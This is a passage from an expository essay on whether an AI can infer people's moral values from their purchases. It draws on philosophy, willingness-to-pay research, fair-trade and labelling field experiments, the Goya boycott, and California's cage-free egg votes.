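Suppose a rule that protects fruit pickers from pesticides makes strawberries more expensive. In a society of 100 people, 90 shoppers each lose 1 unit of utility and 10 pickers each gain 20 (invented numbers). Average utility rises by (200 − 90) / 100, or 1.1 units. A shopper can therefore prefer the cheap strawberries personally and the rule morally, without contradicting herself. Harsanyi says that moral preferences may or may not have much influence on everyday behaviour, so her shopping may not reflect her moral preferences at all.

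Sen thinks Harsanyi's two rankings are still too few. A shopper might buy from a struggling local farm out of loyalty to her neighbourhood, even though she gains nothing and the money would do more good elsewhere. Her motive is neither her own welfare nor impartial concern for everyone, so it fits neither ranking very well.

In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes between people as consumers, who pursue what they want for themselves, and as citizens, who consider what the community should do. He writes that he buys drinks in disposable bottles because he can't be bothered to return the other kind, yet urges his state senator to outlaw disposable bottles. He also asked his students about a ski resort that Disney planned to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many more of them wanted to visit the resort than the undeveloped valley, but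 almost all of them thought that building it would be wrong.

These anecdotes would fit Harsanyi's theory too, but the two men disagree about what a moral judgement is. For Harsanyi, it is a special kind of preference that depends on everybody's personal preferences. So the purchase records of all 100 people would be relevant to the pesticide rule, insofar as they help estimate how much each person would gain or lose. For Sagoff, a citizen's judgement is a belief about what is right and should be assessed by the reasons for it. Asking how much people would pay to have it prevail is, on his view, like settling a trial by auction. If he is right, even perfect data on purchases would be the wrong kind of evidence.

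Sagoff, in *Environmental economics an epitaph*, also doubts that satisfying people's preferences contributes much to social welfare. The economist Kopp, in *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, replies that people choose according to their preferences, which can include ethical concerns about the state of society. Andreoni and Miller's more generous students probably had such preferences. But Kopp's point gives an observer no way to separate the ethical part of a preference from the rest, which premise 2 requires.

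Sagoff may also separate the roles of consumer and citizen too sharply. In *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994), the philosopher Russell Keat accepts many of Sagoff's arguments against cost-benefit analysis but thinks the real conflict is between values that people in a culture share, since they value both protecting nature and consuming things. Keat thinks they must resolve this conflict as citizens. His account seems closer to how people shop. Someone who boycotts a company is acting on a view about society when choosing what to buy, and someone who buys a lavish birthday present may also be acting on a value.

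### Values that resist a price

Premise 2 also assumes that a moral value has a definite weight against money. Elizabeth Anderson disputes this in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), arguing that people value things in different ways, not only to different degrees. They use tools, respect strangers, love friends and admire paintings. Prices suit things that people value for their use, because to price something is to treat it as interchangeable with anything else that costs the same. If you refused $10,000 to stop seeing a friend, it would be odd to conclude that the friendship is worth at least $10,000 to you. Similarly, a shopper who thinks that hens deserve some consideration may pay two dollars more for their sake without thinking that two dollars measures what she owes them.

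People with limited money have to weigh what they care about against what it costs, whether they like it or not. Even parents who love their child decide how much to spend on a car seat. But the amount they spend depends on what car seats cost and how much safer they think the expensive one is, so it is a poor measure of how much they love the child.

Psychologists have studied people who refuse to make such trades. In 1997 Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for values that people say they would not give up for any amount of money or other benefit. They found that people with these values often care little about quantity, so destroying one species may seem as bad to them as destroying a hundred. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars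 on saving a boy's life. They saw long deliberation as a moral failing in itself and judged him more harshly for it, even when he saved the boy.

People are not always as absolute as they say. In 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner found that participants often relaxed their protected values when asked to think of exceptions, or when the harm was small or unlikely. So an AI shouldn't take every "never" literally, but it also shouldn't assume that everyone who says it would accept the harm for a large enough benefit.

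The models from the previous section do this. If a shopper always buys cage-free eggs, the formula we used to estimate w, the dollar value of better treatment for hens, gives an infinite answer. An AI that has to settle on a finite figure will choose one that depends on the prices she faced. If she never had the chance to save more than $3 by buying caged eggs, a w of $6 would fit her purchases almost perfectly, and the AI would confidently predict that she would buy caged eggs to save $10. If she has ruled out caged eggs altogether, that prediction is wrong, and the AI could not have detected the error from her receipts.

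### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong place to start because people construct them from reasons and values. Many of these values are "thick" concepts, which describe something as well as evaluating it. Someone who calls a farm "cruel" rather than just "worse" is describing what happens to the animals there as well as condemning the farm.

One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates her options separately under each concept that matters to her, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and finally acts on the result. For a shopper choosing between cage-free and caged eggs, concern about cruelty favours the cage-free eggs and thrift favours the caged ones. The second step turns these two evaluations into a ranking, and in the third she buys a carton. Habit can store the result, so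 she needn't repeat the process every week. A learning system that keeps only the ranking loses the separate evaluations that produced it.

The reason behind a preference matters most when a new product appears. Suppose two shoppers both pay two dollars more for cage-free eggs, one because she thinks cages are cruel and the other because she wants her food to be as natural as possible. Then a company starts selling egg white made by microbes, without any hens. The first shopper may be delighted, while the second will probably reject it. An AI that had learned only their identical rankings of the old products would have no basis for treating them differently.

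The second step can also fail to produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a hundred dollars to one option would make her prefer it, but it may well not. She still has to choose, and an observer who assumes that every choice reveals a preference will infer one even if she had none.

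In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add that revealed preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. Economists and philosophers have tried to filter out these influences, for example by excluding choices driven by addiction or counting only the preferences a fully informed person would have. But deciding what counts as addiction or full information depends on another normative assumption. Asking people directly about their values raises a similar difficulty. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher would have to ask about particular conflicts, such as whether to tell the truth when a lie would be kinder, and choosing the right conflicts requires some idea of what integrity is.

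This seems right as a criticism of keeping only the ranking, but it is far from a finished method for building an AI. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Researchers understand the crucial second step least. *Amartya Sen's commitments* observed in 2012 that there were no good theories of how people combine principles, identity, solidarity, fairness and self-interest into a decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply some of the missing content, since they learn from text how people use words like "helpful". An AI might learn what cruelty is this way, but it would not learn whether a particular shopper minds it.

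### Whether a value that costs nothing is only talk

The distinctions in this section so far all let a shopper claim a value that her purchases don't show. She can say that she has an ethical preference against cages, that she objects to them as a citizen, or that one can't put a price on a hen, and still buy the cheapest eggs for decades. If she wouldn't pay even one cent more, it is unclear what her value consists of beyond her saying she holds it. People like to sound kind, and surveys tend to exaggerate how ethically they shop. A moral standard that never changes what someone does, however easy the change would be, is hard to tell from talk. As Sen describes it, the case for relying on choices is that there is no other way to understand a person's real preferences.

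This is a good argument against a value that makes no difference to anything, but there are several ways a person can sincerely hold a value and still not shop by it.

A shopper's purchases may not match her values because she is weak-willed. A smoker who wants to quit can buy a packet a day for years, which looks like a strong and stable preference for cigarettes. But he may also buy nicotine patches, ask his friends not to offer him cigarettes, and vote for a tax on tobacco. Similarly, a shopper who means to buy better eggs but never does might be relieved if the shop stopped selling eggs from caged hens. Weakness of will is a poor excuse for someone who has never tried to change and never regrets it, since she more likely has a different aim.

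A shopper who cares about hens may still buy cheap eggs because she has other duties, such as paying for her child's school trip. In Duke Today's *Can You Shop Your Values?* (2026), the sociologist Stephen Vaisey argues that a gap between people's values and their purchases isn't necessarily a sign of hypocrisy, because shoppers trying to be "morally good enough" often balance several legitimate concerns, including fair labour, sustainability, their budgets and their relationships. His view explains how a sincere person could end up with cheap eggs, but not how many of the people who buy them have a competing duty and how many would just rather spend the money on something like beer.

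Duke Today also reports the views of the philosopher Ewan Kingston, who thinks that governments, businesses, experts and consumers share responsibility for harms in supply chains, and that shoppers can't be expected to investigate every product. Someone who agrees might reasonably leave hen housing to the legislature. Judged by her purchases alone, she would seem indifferent to how hens are kept, although her letters to her representative might show that she cares.

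Some values forbid certain options without ranking the rest. Most people would never buy a stolen kidney, but their purchase histories contain no sign of this because nobody has offered them one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that we can model such values as limits that a person stays within while she pursues her other aims. As long as every product on the shelf is within the limits, her choices depend entirely on those other aims. If she does come across something forbidden, she doesn't buy it, but neither would someone who just didn't want it.

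The sceptic can accept all this and still insist that a value must show up somewhere, which seems reasonable. It could show up as guilt, a vote, an effort to change, or a switch to the better eggs once they cost the same. A shopper who shows none of these probably doesn't hold the value, even if she says she cares about hens.

### Three identical baskets and a vegetarian

Three people in a queue could have identical baskets, each including a dozen eggs from caged hens. The first is a parent who thinks cages are cruel but has no money to spare. The second would never knowingly buy anything produced cruelly but believes caged hens are comfortable. The third knows the hens suffer and doesn't care. Premise 2 would assign all three the same low concern for hens.

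Here is what each of them would do if one thing changed:

| | Gets $20 more a week for food | Sees convincing evidence that caged hens suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Parent with no money to spare | Switches to cage-free | Buys caged, since she already knew |
| Believes cages are harmless | Buys caged | Switches to cage-free |
| Doesn't care | Buys caged | Buys caged |

A defender of revealed preference can fairly point out that these are all differences in choice. But to detect them, an observer would need to see the two changes separately and know that nothing else had changed, which a year of ordinary receipts is unlikely to show.

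The parent who buys the cheap eggs may well be acting on a commitment in Sen's sense, because she is responsible for feeding her children. The second shopper cares about hens, but this doesn't affect his choice because he doesn't think cages are cruel. He and the parent share the thick concept of cruelty and disagree only about whether it applies to cages, so an AI that recorded values separately from beliefs would group the two of them together, without the third shopper.

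Sagoff's distinction is of limited help here. In a referendum on banning cages, the parent might vote against the ban because she couldn't afford eggs if it passed. The second shopper would see no reason for the ban, and the third might vote for it to please his daughter. An observer who treated the votes as a direct record of moral values would conclude that only the third shopper objects to cruelty, when he is the only one of the three who doesn't. Harsanyi's test would do better if the parent could carry it out, since she would have to set aside her own poverty and consider the ban from everyone's position. But she would have to state her conclusion, because no purchase or vote would reveal it.

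An AI can just as easily make the opposite mistake and see a moral value where there is none. One vegetarian might simply dislike meat and not have bought any for thirty years, at any price. Another might love bacon, think it is wrong to kill pigs, and give in and buy some about once a month. An AI that compared their receipts would credit the first with the stronger moral conviction, although she has no moral view on the subject.

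Other choices could help to tell the two vegetarians apart. The first may wear leather shoes, eat sweets that contain gelatine, and buy steak for her guests. If a company grew bacon from cells without harming a pig, the second would be eager to eat it, while the first would still find it revolting. But many vegetarians both dislike meat and think that eating it is wrong. Such a person is committed, in Sen's wider sense, if she would still refuse meat even if she came to like it, and she may never have had occasion to find out whether she would.

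## What people say and what they buy

The easiest way to tell the two vegetarians apart would be to ask them why they avoid meat. But researchers have asked many thousands of shoppers about their principles, and shops sell far fewer ethical products than you would expect from the answers. The difference between the ethical purchases people say they make or would make and those they actually make is called the attitude-behaviour gap. If the gap arises because shoppers fail to act on their values, an AI with only their receipts will underestimate those values, but if people exaggerate in surveys, the receipts may be the better evidence.

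Coffee is a typical case. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira cite a 2006 survey in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for fair trade coffee, whose growers receive a guaranteed minimum price. A few years later, fair trade coffee made up just over 3% of the retail coffee market.

It is tempting to subtract one figure from the other and conclude that about 72% of coffee buyers are hypocrites. But the 75% is a share of people and the 3% is a share of sales, and these can differ a lot even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose 60 out of 100 shoppers buy cage-free eggs whenever their shop has them, which is half the time, and the other 40 always buy caged eggs. People who worry about hens may also eat fewer eggs, so let the 60 buy one carton a month each and the 40 buy two. The shop then sells 140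 cartons a month, of which 30 are cage-free. A survey would find that 60% of shoppers buy cage-free eggs when they can, sales would show 21%, and nobody would have lied or fallen short of their principles. (The numbers are invented.)

The coffee drinkers may not have faced the choice the survey described, either. Fair trade coffee had close to 20% of the market for specialty coffee, so someone who drank a cheap instant brand might never have come across it. Other surveys include no questions about buying. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) quotes a common description of the gap, which compares the share of people who consider animal welfare important with the share who buy products labelled for it, but people who call animal welfare important haven't necessarily said they would pay for it.

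### How much people overstate

In a fairer test, researchers offer similar people the same product and make only some of them pay. Economists call the difference between the two groups' answers hypothetical bias.

To find out what people would really pay, researchers often use a lottery that economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. A shopper names the most she would pay for a carton of eggs, say $5, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is $4, she has to buy the eggs for $4. If it is $6, she can't buy them. Her best strategy is to name what the eggs are worth to her, because with a higher figure she might have to pay more than that, and with a lower one she might miss a price she would have accepted.

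Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for a good or one of its features. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that compared hypothetical with real willingness to pay. On average, people overstated it by 21%. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people take more trouble to choose.

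Murphy, Allen and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005) and found that the median ratio of what people said they would pay to what they actually paid was 1.35. They describe a widespread belief among economists that the ratio was two or three. The ratios were very skewed, which helps to explain the difference. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, their median would be 1.35 and their mean about 3.1. They also found weak evidence that the bias is greater for public goods, which many ethical products are supposed to provide.

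An overstatement of 21% can have a large effect on how many people say they would buy something, so it may explain more of the gap than its size suggests. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1.60 extra, and the most that 100 shoppers would really pay extra is spread evenly from nothing to $2. Twenty of them will buy the eggs, but if everyone overstates the most they would pay by 21%, 34 will say they would buy them.

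The average also comes from whole products, and it isn't clear that it applies to a single moral feature. If a shopper would really pay $3 for caged eggs and $4 for cage-free eggs, and overstates both by 21%, she will claim to value the cage-free conditions at $1.21 instead of $1. If she is honest about the caged eggs and overstates only the cage-free ones, she will claim $1.84. In an experiment with beef steaks, Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder found that people overstated what they would pay for a steak but not the difference between two steaks. That result may not carry over to moral features, because few people feel ashamed of wanting a cheaper steak.

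Survey respondents who don't care about sweatshops may well feel ashamed of it and hide it. This tendency to give answers that make oneself look good is called social desirability bias. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, point out that telling an interviewer you support an ethical cause costs nothing, while saying you oppose it can be awkward. They think this almost certainly inflates results such as a 1999 survey's finding that 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it were certified as not made in a sweatshop. Making people pay doesn't remove the bias, because a shopper in a laboratory may spend her own money to impress the experimenter, as some of Andreoni and Miller's students perhaps did.

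The marketing researchers Pat Auger and Timothy Devinney argued in 2007 that most surveys of ethical consumption let people rate one feature after another as important without giving anything up, so a respondent can say that she cares about child labour, animal testing, the rainforest and low prices. The researchers compared ordinary questions about intentions with tasks that forced people to trade such features against price. They concluded that answers to the ordinary questions were too noisy to be of much use and greatly overstated people's willingness to buy ethical products.

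But some surveys are much better than others. In *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), Penn and Hu reviewed 131 studies and found several techniques that reduce the bias. Researchers can warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would spend (economists call this warning "cheap talk"), or stress that honest answers matter. Stressing honesty reduced the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95%, according to Quality Assurance Magazine. Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of their answers, and count a hesitant yes as a no. In *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023), Penn and Hu found strong evidence that this can remove the bias or even overcorrect for it.

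Researchers still disagree about which questions work best. Penn and Hu found less bias in choice experiments, in which people choose between products that differ in price and other features. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that such indirect methods overstated willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than asking people for a figure. This disagreement matters for research on ethical products because most studies that go beyond simple ratings use choice experiments or similar methods.

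### Egg premiums in experiments and in shops

If people exaggerate mainly about morals, surveys and experiments should overstate what they will pay for a product's moral features more than for its other features. In *Consumer Willingness to Pay for Organic and Animal Welfare Product Attributes*, Lai and Yue (2020) compared the results of American experiments on organic food and animal welfare with what shoppers paid for similar features. They estimated what shoppers paid from about 12 million records of egg sales between 2011 and 2017, using only weeks in which a shop sold both organic and cage-free eggs, so shoppers could choose between them.

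| | Median premium in experiments | Median premium in egg sales |
|---|---|---|
| Organic | 20%, across many foods | 15%, or about 41 cents a dozen |
| Animal welfare | 41%, across many foods | About 2% for cage-free, or 5 cents a dozen |

The organic premiums people say they would pay are fairly close to what they actually pay, but the animal welfare premium almost disappears in actual purchases. Lai and Yue suggest that social desirability could be part of the reason. People mostly buy organic food because they think it is healthier, so they have less reason to exaggerate, whereas admitting to little interest in animals goes against social norms.

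The contrast is weaker than it looks. Most of the animal welfare experiments were about pork, chicken or dairy products, and a single study of ice cream and cheese found premiums of up to 341%. Without that study, the median premium falls from 41% to 25%. The one experiment in the review that tested eggs found that people would pay 8% more, or 21 cents a dozen, for cage-free eggs from hens with access to the outdoors, and 18% more for cage-free eggs from hens that weren't forced to moult. Twenty-one cents is still about four times as much as five cents, but these figures don't show that people exaggerate their concern for hens twentyfold.

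The sales estimates have problems too. Five cents is the middle of a very wide range of estimates, many of which can't be right. Lai and Yue estimated a separate premium for each shop and year, and more than a quarter of these estimates imply that shoppers would pay at least 70 cents a dozen to avoid cage-free eggs. It is hard to believe that shoppers in so many places prefer eggs from caged hens. In more than a quarter of cases, the model's results also imply that shoppers bought more of a product when its price rose, which reverses the sign of any premium calculated from that response.

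Lai and Yue avoid claiming that any particular bias caused the difference. Vukina and colleagues prefer another explanation, that animal welfare is a public good and private purchases can be a very poor guide to what people would pay for one. They also use it to explain why Californians voted to ban eggs that most of them were buying.

More surveys won't settle the question if they share the same bias. A review of 173 papers found that people would pay 29% more on average for food with sustainability labels (reported by Ingredients Network in *Which sustainability-related labels are consumers willing to pay a premium for?*, 2025). Li and Kallas (2021) arrived at 29.5% from 80 studies. The two figures would be just as close even if most respondents in both sets of studies had exaggerated by a similar amount.

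### Labels in real shops

Field experiments avoid many of these problems because shoppers spend their own money and usually don't know they're in a study. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira ran two such experiments in 26 American grocery stores in 2008 and 2009, using the two best-selling fair trade coffees, which customers scooped from bins.

Both coffees were already fair trade, so the researchers could change the label without changing the coffee. For four weeks, half the stores put a fair trade label on the bins and the rest used a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. Then the stores swapped labels. Prices stayed the same. The fair trade label increased sales by about 10% overall, with 8% for a French roast and 13% for a cheaper blend.

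In the second experiment, all the stores displayed a fair trade label, but at any one time half of them charged a dollar a pound more and told customers that the higher price supported fair trade. When the price of the blend rose from $10.99 to $11.99, its sales fell by 30%. Past sales suggest that the same price rise without a fair trade message would have reduced sales by about as much. Sales of the French roast hardly changed when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. The estimate was a 2% rise, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 19%. Even a 12% fall would be much smaller than the fall of about a third expected from past sales. That expectation is based on weeks when the stores had cut prices, though, and people may react differently to a price rise.

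So at least some of the people who told pollsters they would pay more for fair trade coffee were probably telling the truth. The results also show that an observer can learn little about a buyer's values from one bag of labelled coffee. For every 100 bags the stores sold with the brand label, they sold about 110 with the fair trade label at the same price. Roughly 100 of those 110 would have sold anyway, so an AI that took each one as a sign of concern for farmers would mostly be detecting a preference for French roast. Paying an extra dollar is better evidence, but the stores didn't record who bought what, so nobody knows whether the customers who paid it were the ones the label had attracted.

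Hainmueller and Hiscox tested whether signs about fair labour affected sales at 111 outlet stores of the clothing brand Banana Republic. For four weeks in 2010, about a third of the stores marked three products with signs about the company's commitment to fair and safe working conditions. Another third had signs about fashion, and the rest had no signs. The fair labour sign increased sales of a $130 women's suit by 14% compared with no sign, while the fashion sign had no clear effect. Neither sign clearly affected sales of $18 yoga trousers or $12 T-shirts.

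The suit result is less certain than the coffee results. Even if the signs had made no difference to anyone, there would have been about a 17% chance of seeing an effect this strong for at least one of the three products. The stores also charged the same price with and without the signs, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would pay more for fair labour. And some customers may have bought the suits for their quality, reasoning that a company that treats its workers well probably makes its clothes well too.

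Hainmueller and Hiscox describe two earlier experiments with different results. In a Michigan department store, researchers sold identical athletic socks in two groups, one with a label about good working conditions. At the same price, only 43% of customers bought the labelled socks, fewer than if they had chosen at random. When the labelled socks cost more, about 25% still bought them. That is far below 76%, but these customers paid extra for a sock that differed only in its label. In a New York shop, sales of towels and candles rose after the shop labelled them as fairly made, and rose again when it raised their prices by 10% to 20%. People don't usually buy more of something because it costs more, so many customers may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality.

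A much larger study, the University of Hamburg's *Labels Do Not Lead to More Sustainable Consumption in University Cafeterias* (2026), analysed more than 1.7 million meals that people bought at three German university canteens over three years. It found no evidence that people chose dishes more often when they had climate, health or animal welfare labels, and in some cases people chose them less often. The analysis allowed for prices, the popularity of each dish, the other dishes on offer and a general trend towards vegetarian food.

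Several differences may explain why a label would increase sales of coffee but not lunch. In follow-up studies, people expected labelled dishes to taste better, but they also expected dishes with health or animal welfare labels to cost more, which could put students off. Switching from schnitzel to lentils also changes the whole meal, so it is harder than switching between two similar coffees. And a student who cares about the climate may have learned nothing from the label because she already knew that lentils are better for it. Carbon labels can still work by drawing attention to emissions, as the economist Anna Schulze Tilling found in her own experiments.

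The canteen results are strong evidence that such labels rarely change what students buy for lunch, but much weaker evidence that students don't care about animals. Students who cared and students who didn't could both have ignored the label, for different reasons.

### What a current survey can add

*The Sustainability Reality Check*, which the polling company Ipsos published in September 2026, describes people as still very concerned about climate change but limited by the cost of living. They keep up habits that also save money, such as using less energy, but find expensive ones harder to maintain. The share of people who say that environmental problems need action now is rising again after a period of decline. Many think governments and businesses have more responsibility for solving these problems than individuals do.

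A survey like this can show what people are willing to say, and is especially useful for tracking changes. If people exaggerate their concern by about the same amount every year, a rise in reported concern still suggests that actual concern has risen. Surveys can also record opinions that purchases don't reveal, such as the view that companies should act first.

The survey can't show how much anyone would pay, or whether the people who blame the cost of living would buy differently if they had more money. "I can't afford it" is a socially acceptable reason to give an interviewer, and some people who give it would spend a pay rise on something else, such as a holiday. The habits people have kept up are not conclusive evidence of their values either, because a household that turns down the heating may only want a lower bill.

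### Boycotts and buycotts

People don't explain most of their purchases. Boycotts are an exception, because their organisers give a reason for not buying and invite others to join. So are "buycotts", in which people buy a company's products to support it. If any consumer choices clearly express people's values, these should.

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin American food brand Goya, praised President Donald Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a buycott. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used household purchase records to measure the effect. The records covered 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product in 2019 or 2020 (Kellogg Insight, *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, 2023).

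Goya's sales rose by 22%, not the 1,000% that Unanue claimed, and the increase was gone within three weeks. In heavily Republican counties, sales rose by 56.4%. Anyone following the news would have expected heavy losses instead. The media published over 1,500 stories with the company's name in the headline, only 18 of which mentioned the buycott, and calls for a boycott also dominated social media.

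The boycott of Goya had little effect. Latino customers, Goya's core market, didn't buy less, although prominent Latino figures had supported it. SciTechDaily reports that the boycott had a modest effect in heavily Democratic counties for up to eight weeks, longer than the buycott's effect lasted.

Goya's sales don't show that its critics cared less than its supporters. Only about 7% of American households bought Goya products regularly, so the other 93% had little or nothing to stop buying, however angry they were. A receipt without Goya beans from one of those households is therefore almost no evidence of what its members thought about the controversy. But any household could join the buycott by buying a can. Regular customers also gave up more by boycotting than new customers did by joining the buycott, because some of Goya's products, such as its adobo seasoning, have no close substitute.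 A regular customer who disliked what Unanue said might reasonably have kept buying them.

Even purchases with a declared reason are ambiguous. In the two weeks after Unanue's remarks, 16.9% of Goya's buyers were first-time customers. Some of them must have wanted to support the company, but any company gets some new customers in two weeks, and others may have noticed the brand only because it was widely covered in the news. According to Kellogg Insight, researchers still need to examine this last possibility.

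First-time buyers from heavily Republican areas didn't keep buying Goya after the buycott, but it is very unlikely that their political convictions disappeared in three weeks. They had probably bought the beans to make a point, and one purchase was enough to make it. An AI that measured conviction by monthly spending on Goya would have wrongly inferred that their convictions changed suddenly in July and again in August.

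### Correcting the receipts

Purchases can exaggerate moral concern as well as hide it. *The price of happy hens* (Chang, Lusk and Norwood, 2010) estimated that about 42% of the usual premium for cage-free eggs came from their colour. Cage-free eggs are more often brown, and some people will pay more for a brown egg. So if cage-free eggs cost a dollar more, only about 58 cents of that would have anything to do with how the hens live. An AI that attributed the whole dollar to concern for hens would overestimate that concern by more than 70%.

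Chang and colleagues could estimate this because shops also sell brown eggs from caged hens. Other features nearly always come together, so sales data can't show how much shoppers value each one. Organic chicken, for example, is also free-range, and many shoppers believe it tastes better. Researchers can vary each feature and the price independently in a choice experiment, but a supermarket has no reason to do so.

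Ribeiro, Gschwandtner and Revoredo-Giha (2026), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences for valuing attributes*, analysed British supermarket purchases of chicken together with a choice experiment from the same year. The premium for organic chicken was more than twice as high in the experiment as in the purchases. Combining the two sets of data gave an estimate 9% higher than the one from the experiment alone.

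This would make sense if the purchase data had hidden part of what people would pay for organic chicken by mixing it up with other features. But combining the data can't show whether people in the experiment were honest. In earlier work that used some of the same survey data, Gschwandtner and Michael Burton found that techniques for reducing hypothetical bias could cut stated values to as little as 46% of their uncorrected level. A correction that large would bring the stated premium for organic chicken down to about the premium in the purchase data. The best estimate is therefore either roughly the supermarket figure or more than twice as much, depending on which problem one thinks is more serious.

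Purchases and survey answers both have some value as evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Kathleen Brooks and Jayson Lusk combined supermarket records of milk purchases with a survey about milk from cloned cows, which no shop sold. The combined data predicted choices outside the original sample better than either source did alone.

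## What people vote for and what they buy

When people's purchases conflict with their stated values, votes are harder to dismiss than survey answers, which people can give without sacrificing anything. Californians have voted twice to restrict the caging of hens, both times by large majorities, while most of the eggs they bought came from caged hens.

In November 2008, 63.5% of California voters approved Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs. Before the vote, less than 10% of the eggs sold in the state were cage-free or organic, according to *Putting the Chicken Before the Egg Price* (Malone and Lusk, 2016). Nationally, the share for all specialty eggs was 3.8% in January 2010 (Bovay and Sumner, 2013). Farmers could comply with Proposition 2 by using larger cages. Proposition 12, which passed in November 2018 with about 62%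 of the vote, banned the sale of eggs from hens kept in any kind of cage, starting in 2022.

Vukina and colleagues found from shops' sales records that cage-free eggs made up about 15% of egg sales in California in 2018 and cost $1.37 a dozen more than eggs from caged hens. Yet 62% of voters there supported banning eggs from caged hens. Economists call this difference the vote-buy gap, which is the share of voters who support banning a product's cheaper, less ethical version minus the market share of the ethical version. In this case, it was about 47 percentage points. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, puts the cage-free share at 25%, which would still leave a gap of 37 points.

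Some of the gap may come from voters' concern for pigs and calves, since Proposition 12 also set standards for them. Vegans account for little of it, because only about 3% of Californians never buy eggs. The pattern also appears outside animal welfare. In 1976, Michigan voters approved refundable deposits on drinks containers by 64% to 36%, when returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases.

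### How one person can do both

Sagoff would say that people vote differently from how they buy because they have separate roles as citizens and consumers. Vukina and colleagues show that a person with a single set of preferences can also make both choices without hypocrisy.

In their model, each shopper buys a dozen eggs, either caged at price p₁ or cage-free at price p₂, and gets the same benefit u from eating them. She also minds hens being in cages, whoever buys the eggs. Let λ (lambda) be her aversion, meaning the dollar value she places on avoiding one dozen eggs from caged hens, and let N be the number of other people who buy such eggs. Her two options are then worth:

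Caged eggs: u − p₁ − λ(N + 1)

Cage-free eggs: u − p₂ − λN

Her own choice removes only one dozen caged eggs from the total, so she buys cage-free eggs if λ, the value she places on avoiding that dozen, is greater than the price difference, p₂ − p₁. At the 2018 prices, that difference is $1.37.

A ban also makes her pay p₂, but it removes the other N cartons as well, so she ends up with u − p₂. If she would otherwise have bought caged eggs, the ban leaves her better off when λ(N + 1) > p₂ − p₁, or:

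λ > (p₂ − p₁) / (N + 1)

Suppose her λ is 50 cents and nine other people buy caged eggs. In the shop, avoiding one caged carton would cost her $1.37 and is worth only 50 cents to her, so she buys the caged eggs. The ban costs her the same $1.37 but removes ten cartons, which is worth $5 to her, so she votes for it. Her choices differ even though her λ is the same in both cases.

This happens because better treatment of hens is a public good, so each shopper has a reason to let others pay for it. Most people wouldn't send the government a donation to build a road, but many would vote for a tax that made everyone contribute. Like Tony with his Christmas fair, the shopper would pay if the others did, and a ban makes sure that they do.

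### Fitting the model to California

To predict market shares and votes, Vukina and colleagues suppose that a fraction r of people don't care about hens at all, so their λ is zero. The λ of everyone else is spread evenly between zero and some upper limit h. Only people with a λ above the price gap buy cage-free eggs:

Cage-free share = (1 − r) × (1 − (p₂ − p₁)/h)

Millions of Californians buy caged eggs, so N is huge and the λ needed to support a ban is practically zero. Nearly everyone who cares at all should vote for it:

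Share voting for the ban ≈ 1 − r

Vote-buy gap ≈ (1 − r) × (p₂ − p₁)/h

We can choose r and h to match the 2018 figures. (This calculation is only an illustration, and Vukina and colleagues don't make it.) If r is 0.38, then 62% vote for the ban. If h is about $1.81, the cage-free share is 0.62 × (1 − 1.37/1.81), or 15%, which gives the gap of 47 points. Out of 100 Californians, we would have:

| Number of people | Aversion to a dozen caged eggs | Buy | Vote on the ban |
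|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | None | Caged | Against |
| 47 | Up to $1.37 | Caged | For |
| 15 | $1.37 to $1.81 | Cage-free | For |

The model shows that a gap as large as California's could arise even if every voter and shopper were sincere and well informed. Its fit to the two shares isn't evidence that it is right, because matching two shares by adjusting two numbers is easy.

### What an AI would miss

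An AI with only the sales figures would see 85 purchases of caged eggs and could not tell the 47 people in the middle row from the 38 above them. If it took buying caged eggs as a sign of indifference, it would be wrong about 55% of the buyers. If it also assumed that people vote for what they buy, it would predict that the ban would get 15% of the vote.

About 76% of people who care buy caged eggs, and everyone who doesn't care buys them too. Buying caged eggs is therefore only weak evidence that someone doesn't care. The likelihood ratio of caring to not caring is about 0.76 to 1, close to the ratio for the 200 invented shoppers.

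Price changes would help with part of the problem. If cage-free eggs cost only 50 cents more, the model predicts that 45% of people would buy them, and the AI could work out that many people who had turned them down at a higher price still cared a little. But no series of prices would show how people feel about the eggs that others buy. In an imaginary second California, people mind only the eggs they buy themselves, because they want no part in caging hens. If their λs were spread out in the same way, they would buy exactly the same eggs at every price. Yet at most 15% would have a reason to vote for the ban, because it would only make everyone else pay more for eggs they had already turned down.

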